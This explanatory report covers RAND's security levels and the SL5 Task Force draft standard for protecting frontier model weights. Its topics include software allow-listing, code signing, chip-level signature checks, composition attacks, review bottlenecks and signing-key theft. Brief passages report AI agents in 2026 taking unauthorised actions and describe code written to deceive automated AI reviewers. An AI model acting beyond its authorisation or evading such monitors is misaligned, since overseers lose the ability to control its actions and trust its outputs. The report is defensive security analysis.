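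SL5 stands for Security Level 5, one of five levels that RAND, a US research organisation, defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND first interviewed more than 30 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and national security officials. For each level, RAND describes the attacks a laboratory should be able to stop and estimates the minimum measures for stopping them. The measures are cumulative, so a laboratory at SL4 also needs those from SL1 to SL3.

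| Level | Attacks it should stop | Main measures for software |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Check a program's reputation before adopting it |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Review suppliers' security; follow a standard for secure development |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keep an inventory of software; keep code that accesses the weights simple, with very little outside code |
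| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Strict application allow-listing, especially for sandboxes; SLSA Level 3 for all software |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use software only from in-house developers or extremely reliable suppliers |

RAND first calls for an allow list at SL4. The SL3 rule on code that accesses the weights covers fewer programs. It would suit a small program that answers customers' requests to a model, but it is poorly suited to a training job because the training framework reads the weights and depends on many outside packages.

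The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top two levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration, and strict control of research code is probably one of them. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community.

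RAND's later guidance for AI systems in general is less strict. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) matches safeguards to each phase of a system's life. For the design phase, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends repositories of vetted packages, hardened training environments, and limits on who may start or change a training run. A curated mirror would meet the first recommendation, but the design-phase controls do not include an authorised software list.

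### A first draft with a deadline of 2028 or 2029

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit that brings together security engineers from frontier laboratories, data-centre companies and government. It began work in March 2025. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. In March 2026 the group published version 0.1 of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, the same format NIST used for supercomputers. The web version (SL5 Task Force, 2026), last updated on 4 June 2026, is still numbered 0.1 and contains 43 controls.

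Thiergart and colleagues assume a far stronger adversary than the one Anthropic's ASL-3 measures address. It is comparable to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It can also use a state's infrastructure and the access that state has built up over decades.

The draft deliberately covers only measures that laboratories must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It leaves most ordinary security controls to later versions, which will build on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department standard for cloud systems. The task force lists security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI in the acknowledgements, but notes that this does not mean they endorse everything in the draft.

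Most laboratories were far from SL5 when work on the draft standard began. In a May 2025 talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3. She had no published data to rely on, and the estimate is now well over a year old.

### Code inside and outside a Weight Enclave

Under the draft, a laboratory develops and trains its most capable models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. This network contains Weight Enclaves, isolated groups of machines that hold the weights of "covered models", the models the laboratory decides need SL5 protection. Any work that needs direct access to those weights must happen in an enclave, including training, fine-tuning, running the model, and mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of how a model works internally.

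CM-7(5), NIST's allow-by-exception control, is the only configuration-management control in the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues apply it most strictly inside the enclaves, where all code must be tested and signed before anyone installs it. Unlike NIST's HPC overlay, the draft permits unlisted software only on machines that do not hold the weights.

The draft also forbids interactive coding environments, such as notebooks and Python prompts, inside an enclave. This closes part of the interpreter gap, because nobody can type new instructions into an approved copy of Python. The operator still has to stop Python from reading unsigned scripts, and the draft does not name a mechanism for this on the enclave's ordinary processors. One option would be a signed, read-only container with no access to outside folders.

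In the rest of the air-gapped network, researchers can run code that has not passed full human review, but only in a confined physical or virtual machine with limited privileges. The wording of this restriction comes from CM-7(6), NIST's optional control on confined environments. Software outside these environments should follow "allow-by-exception principles", but the laboratory can balance them against the speed of development, which leaves plenty of room for interpretation.

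The draft does not specify how often to review the list, how finely to divide programs, or how an operator would withdraw approval from signed code after someone finds a flaw in it. A signature remains mathematically valid however old the code is, so the enclave would need a separate record of signatures it no longer accepts.

### Testing, signing and the accelerators

For testing, Thiergart and colleagues refer to SA-11, NIST's control on developer testing. In its discussion of SA-11, NIST suggests code review, penetration testing and automated analysis. The guidance in the SL5 draft mostly concerns hardware, such as detecting counterfeit parts and inspecting components. Enclave software must undergo testing "appropriate to the nation-state threat model", but a laboratory would have to work out for itself which tests a training script should pass.

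For signing, the SL5 draft standard refers to SC-12, NIST's control on creating and managing cryptographic keys, but has no entry for it, so only NIST's general text applies. The laboratory decides who may sign, where to keep the keys and what to do if someone steals one.

The draft is much more specific about accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that do most of the computation. Under SI-7(15), the control on code authentication, an accelerator in an enclave must check the signature on all code before executing it. This includes "operator binaries", the compiled routines for single operations such as matrix multiplication. The chip would refuse unsigned code even if an attacker had taken over the host computer that controls it. On an ordinary Linux node, fapolicyd cannot monitor what the GPU executes. Other controls require the chip to accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer and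 to prove its identity and configuration before other machines send it sensitive data.

This requirement conflicts with just-in-time compilation, because code compiled during the run would have no signature and the chip would reject it. A service inside the enclave could sign the code automatically, but it would also sign code generated by a malicious script. It is safer to compile and sign every routine before the run. If a researcher changes the model's dimensions, the framework may need new routines, which would also have to be compiled and signed.

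Current chips do not fully meet the requirement. Thiergart and colleagues cite Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the host's main processor. Chip makers need years to add such features, so laboratories would have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards published shortly before the draft, supports this focus on the chip. It finds that the networks linking accelerators lack the points where ordinary security tools inspect traffic and enforce rules. A chip that checks its own code would supply one such point. But the review also finds that buyers have little leverage because only a few companies make this hardware. A single laboratory might therefore ask for signature checks and not get them. The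 review's near-term recommendations cover stored copies of models, management networks, firmware and incident response, but not lists of authorised software.

### One change to a training script

Suppose the researcher from the earlier examples wants to change the order of a covered model's training data and record more measurements from inside the model. The draft sets the main restrictions but not a procedure, so some steps below are assumptions about how a laboratory would apply them.

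| Step | Where delay arises | What she can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the script on the air-gapped network | She has to enter a hardened room, with an escort unless she holds the highest clearance | Work from an ordinary laptop or install a package from the internet |
| Try it on a smaller model in a confined environment | Little extra delay | Try it on the covered model |
| Run the required tests | The laboratory decides how extensive they are | Skip them for a one-line fix |
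| Wait for human review | The reviewers' queue | Start the real run in the meantime |
| Compile and sign the script and its GPU routines | The build, and finding the people who may sign | Let the framework compile new routines during the run |
| Run it in the enclave | Moving the signed files in and waiting for free machines | Pause the run, inspect it at a prompt or patch it |
| Collect the results | The limit on data leaving the enclave | Copy large measurements to her own workspace |

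The first step could be the most disruptive for researchers used to working anywhere. The hardened rooms follow a standard for US intelligence facilities. Thiergart and colleagues allow a laboratory to have these rooms at several sites, including remote offices, so researchers might not have to move to the data centre. But someone with the top clearance must continuously escort anyone without it, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A laboratory would have to get clearance for a large share of its researchers or employ many escorts.

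The restrictions affect debugging most, because some errors appear only at full scale. Suppose an engineer needs six attempts to fix one. At an interactive prompt, with five minutes per attempt, she would finish in half an hour. If testing, review and signing take four hours per attempt, she would need 24 working hours, or three working days. The laboratory could shorten this by signing a version of the script that records far more diagnostic information from the start. She would then need fewer attempts but would have to guess in advance what might go wrong.

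The ban on interactive coding would also hinder exploratory interpretability research. A researcher who finds an unexpected pattern inside a model usually wants to follow it up at once with a slightly different measurement. Under the draft, each new measurement on a covered model would need its own tested and signed code. Laboratories use this research partly to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, so the ban would slow some safety work as well as product development.

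One remedy is a signed tool with a fixed menu of measurements, which would let the researcher choose a layer of the model and a type of analysis without writing code. RAND recommends restricted interfaces to the weights for much the same reason, and believes they can ease the conflict between security and productivity. A tool that accepts only a few settings will often lack the measurement she needs, but one that accepts arbitrary formulas becomes another interpreter, and she is in effect running unreviewed code. She could also explore on a smaller model outside the enclave and submit only the final analysis for signing, but the pattern she is investigating might not exist in the smaller model.

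A training script may read its learning rate, data sources and output folder from a separate settings file, and the draft also does not make clear whether an edit to that file counts as new code. Exempting settings would let researchers tune a run quickly, but it would be less strict than Google's internal system, which requires review of settings by default.

### Programs written by AI systems

An authorised list works best when a program exists long enough for someone to examine it and has an author who can answer questions. Thiergart and colleagues expect that a laboratory needing SL5 will be close to fully automated AI research, with covered models writing and running experiments themselves. These models may write a program, run it once and discard it within minutes.

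If 100 AI agents each ran a new program every two minutes, they would produce 72,000 programs a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 12,000 hours, a day's work for 1,500 people, so no review team could keep up. Approving the agent software instead would take one allowlist entry, but reviewers would learn almost nothing from that entry about what the agents might do. Like the Python interpreter, the agent software acts on text it receives after approval, and the model writes much of that text. In 2026, agents at more than one laboratory took actions that nobody had authorised.

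The draft standard calls for confining the experiment code that a covered model writes, instead of adding it to an allowlist. The model runs inside a Weight Enclave, but its experiments run outside, in confined environments on the wider network. To reduce the amount of data leaving the enclave, the model could send out only a high-level plan, which a less capable model outside would turn into code. In both cases, the experiment runs on machines that do not hold the covered model's weights, so malicious or faulty code cannot read the weights directly.

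This appears to be looser than RAND's SL4 measure, which calls for strict allow-listing "especially for sandboxes". A sandbox is this kind of confined environment, and RAND's SL5 includes every SL4 measure. An operator could reconcile the two by listing the software that makes up the sandbox, such as the operating system, the interpreter and the approved packages, but not the experiments inside it. That would at least limit the tools available to an experiment that misbehaved.

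Confinement works well for an experiment that trains a small model from scratch, but an experiment that needs the covered model's weights still has to go through testing and signing. Successful confined experiments eventually go through the same process, because the laboratory will want to use their results in the training code for its next model. Faster research in the confined environments would therefore mean more changes for the enclave's reviewers to check.

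Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research and software that would help a rival build a similar model. Much of it would be on the wider network, on the machines where unreviewed code runs. A later RAND report, which extends RAND's security levels to such "algorithmic insights", notes that they are spread across code, documents and conversations and can leak through channels that carry very little data. A limit on outgoing data is much better at stopping a file of several terabytes than at stopping a few lines of code. To protect these secrets, the laboratory would depend on the air gap, staff vetting and limits on what each confined environment can read. The draft does not specify those limits.

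This version also contains no measures aimed specifically at a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider and expect defences against states to cover much of the danger. Later versions will probably address it more directly. Until then, laboratories have little guidance on whether AI agents should be able to exchange messages or files between their confined environments.

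### Harmful combinations of approved code

Even perfect signature checks would leave the enclave open to what the draft calls composition attacks. Suppose training needs one approved routine that copies a block of weights into working memory, another that rearranges numbers, and a third that writes results to an output file. An attacker who controlled the host could run them in an order that wrote the weights to the output file, disguised as results, and every routine would still have a valid signature. This resembles the interpreter gap, because the chip checks each routine but software on the host controls which ones run and when.

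Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. In the first, the accelerator's firmware checks that routines run in an approved sequence. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, includes such a mechanism. In the second, the laboratory combines many small operations into a few larger programs, called fused kernels, and verifies that these cannot leak data either alone or together. The second defence would not require the chip maker's cooperation, but it would complicate the laboratory's own software.

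Both defences suit ordinary training better than research, because a training run repeats nearly the same sequence of operations many times. Interpretability researchers keep changing the sequence, and each change would need a new approval. After the June update, the SL5 Task Force still lists the feasibility of these mechanisms for training, fine-tuning, interpretability and running models as an open question. This is a serious gap, since those are an enclave's main tasks.

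### Reviewers and signing keys

Review can become a bottleneck well before reviewers are busy all day. In a simple queueing model, one reviewer receives requests at random times, and reviews vary in length but average 30 minutes. If the reviewer is busy half the time, a change waits an average of 30 minutes before review begins. The average wait is two hours if the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time, and nine and a half hours at 95 per cent. A laboratory that wants short waits has to employ reviewers who often have nothing to review, which managers may find hard to justify. Reviewers with a long queue are also more likely to approve changes they have barely read.

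AI systems could do some of the reviewing, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code intended to deceive automated reviewers. They require the laboratory to hold all outside data, including code, in a physically separate area until it passes screening, but concede that no current method reliably detects deceptive content from a sophisticated attacker. If the same model wrote and reviewed the code, a single weakness could affect both the code and the review.

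Reducing the code in the enclave would probably help more than reviewing it faster. The draft calls for "only minimal necessary software" there, a requirement the SL5 Task Force kept in the web version. RAND similarly wants the security-critical parts of an SL4 system to be small enough for people to examine thoroughly. But today's training software is large, and Thiergart said in 2025 that nobody yet knew what a radically simpler version would look like.

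Signing keys are an obvious target, because an attacker who obtained one could sign malicious code that every machine in the enclave would accept. RAND cites press reports of attackers repeatedly hijacking Microsoft's signing keys. It also cites Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, whose makers forged a Microsoft signature without stealing a key, by exploiting a weak hash algorithm.

The draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations. The laboratory selects these operations, with an emphasis on those involving covered models or the keys that protect them. One way to enforce this is to split a key so that no single person holds all of it. A laboratory could reasonably apply the two-person rule to its code-signing keys, although the draft does not explicitly require it. Splitting a key makes it harder to steal, but two honest people could still sign malicious code that reviewers failed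 to detect.

The laboratory has no control over the manufacturer's firmware key. If someone stole it, they could sign firmware that switches off the accelerator's other protections. Thiergart and colleagues recommend testing a sample of chips before accepting delivery, partly to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware. A chip could pass that test and still accept malicious firmware signed with the stolen key.

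If the signing system fails, the last barrier is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. The draft does not set a figure, but at 100 kilobytes a second, for example, one terabyte of weights would take about 116 days to leave, which would give the laboratory time to notice. The draft acknowledges that the method works only if the model is much larger than the results that legitimately have to leave. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, but others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.
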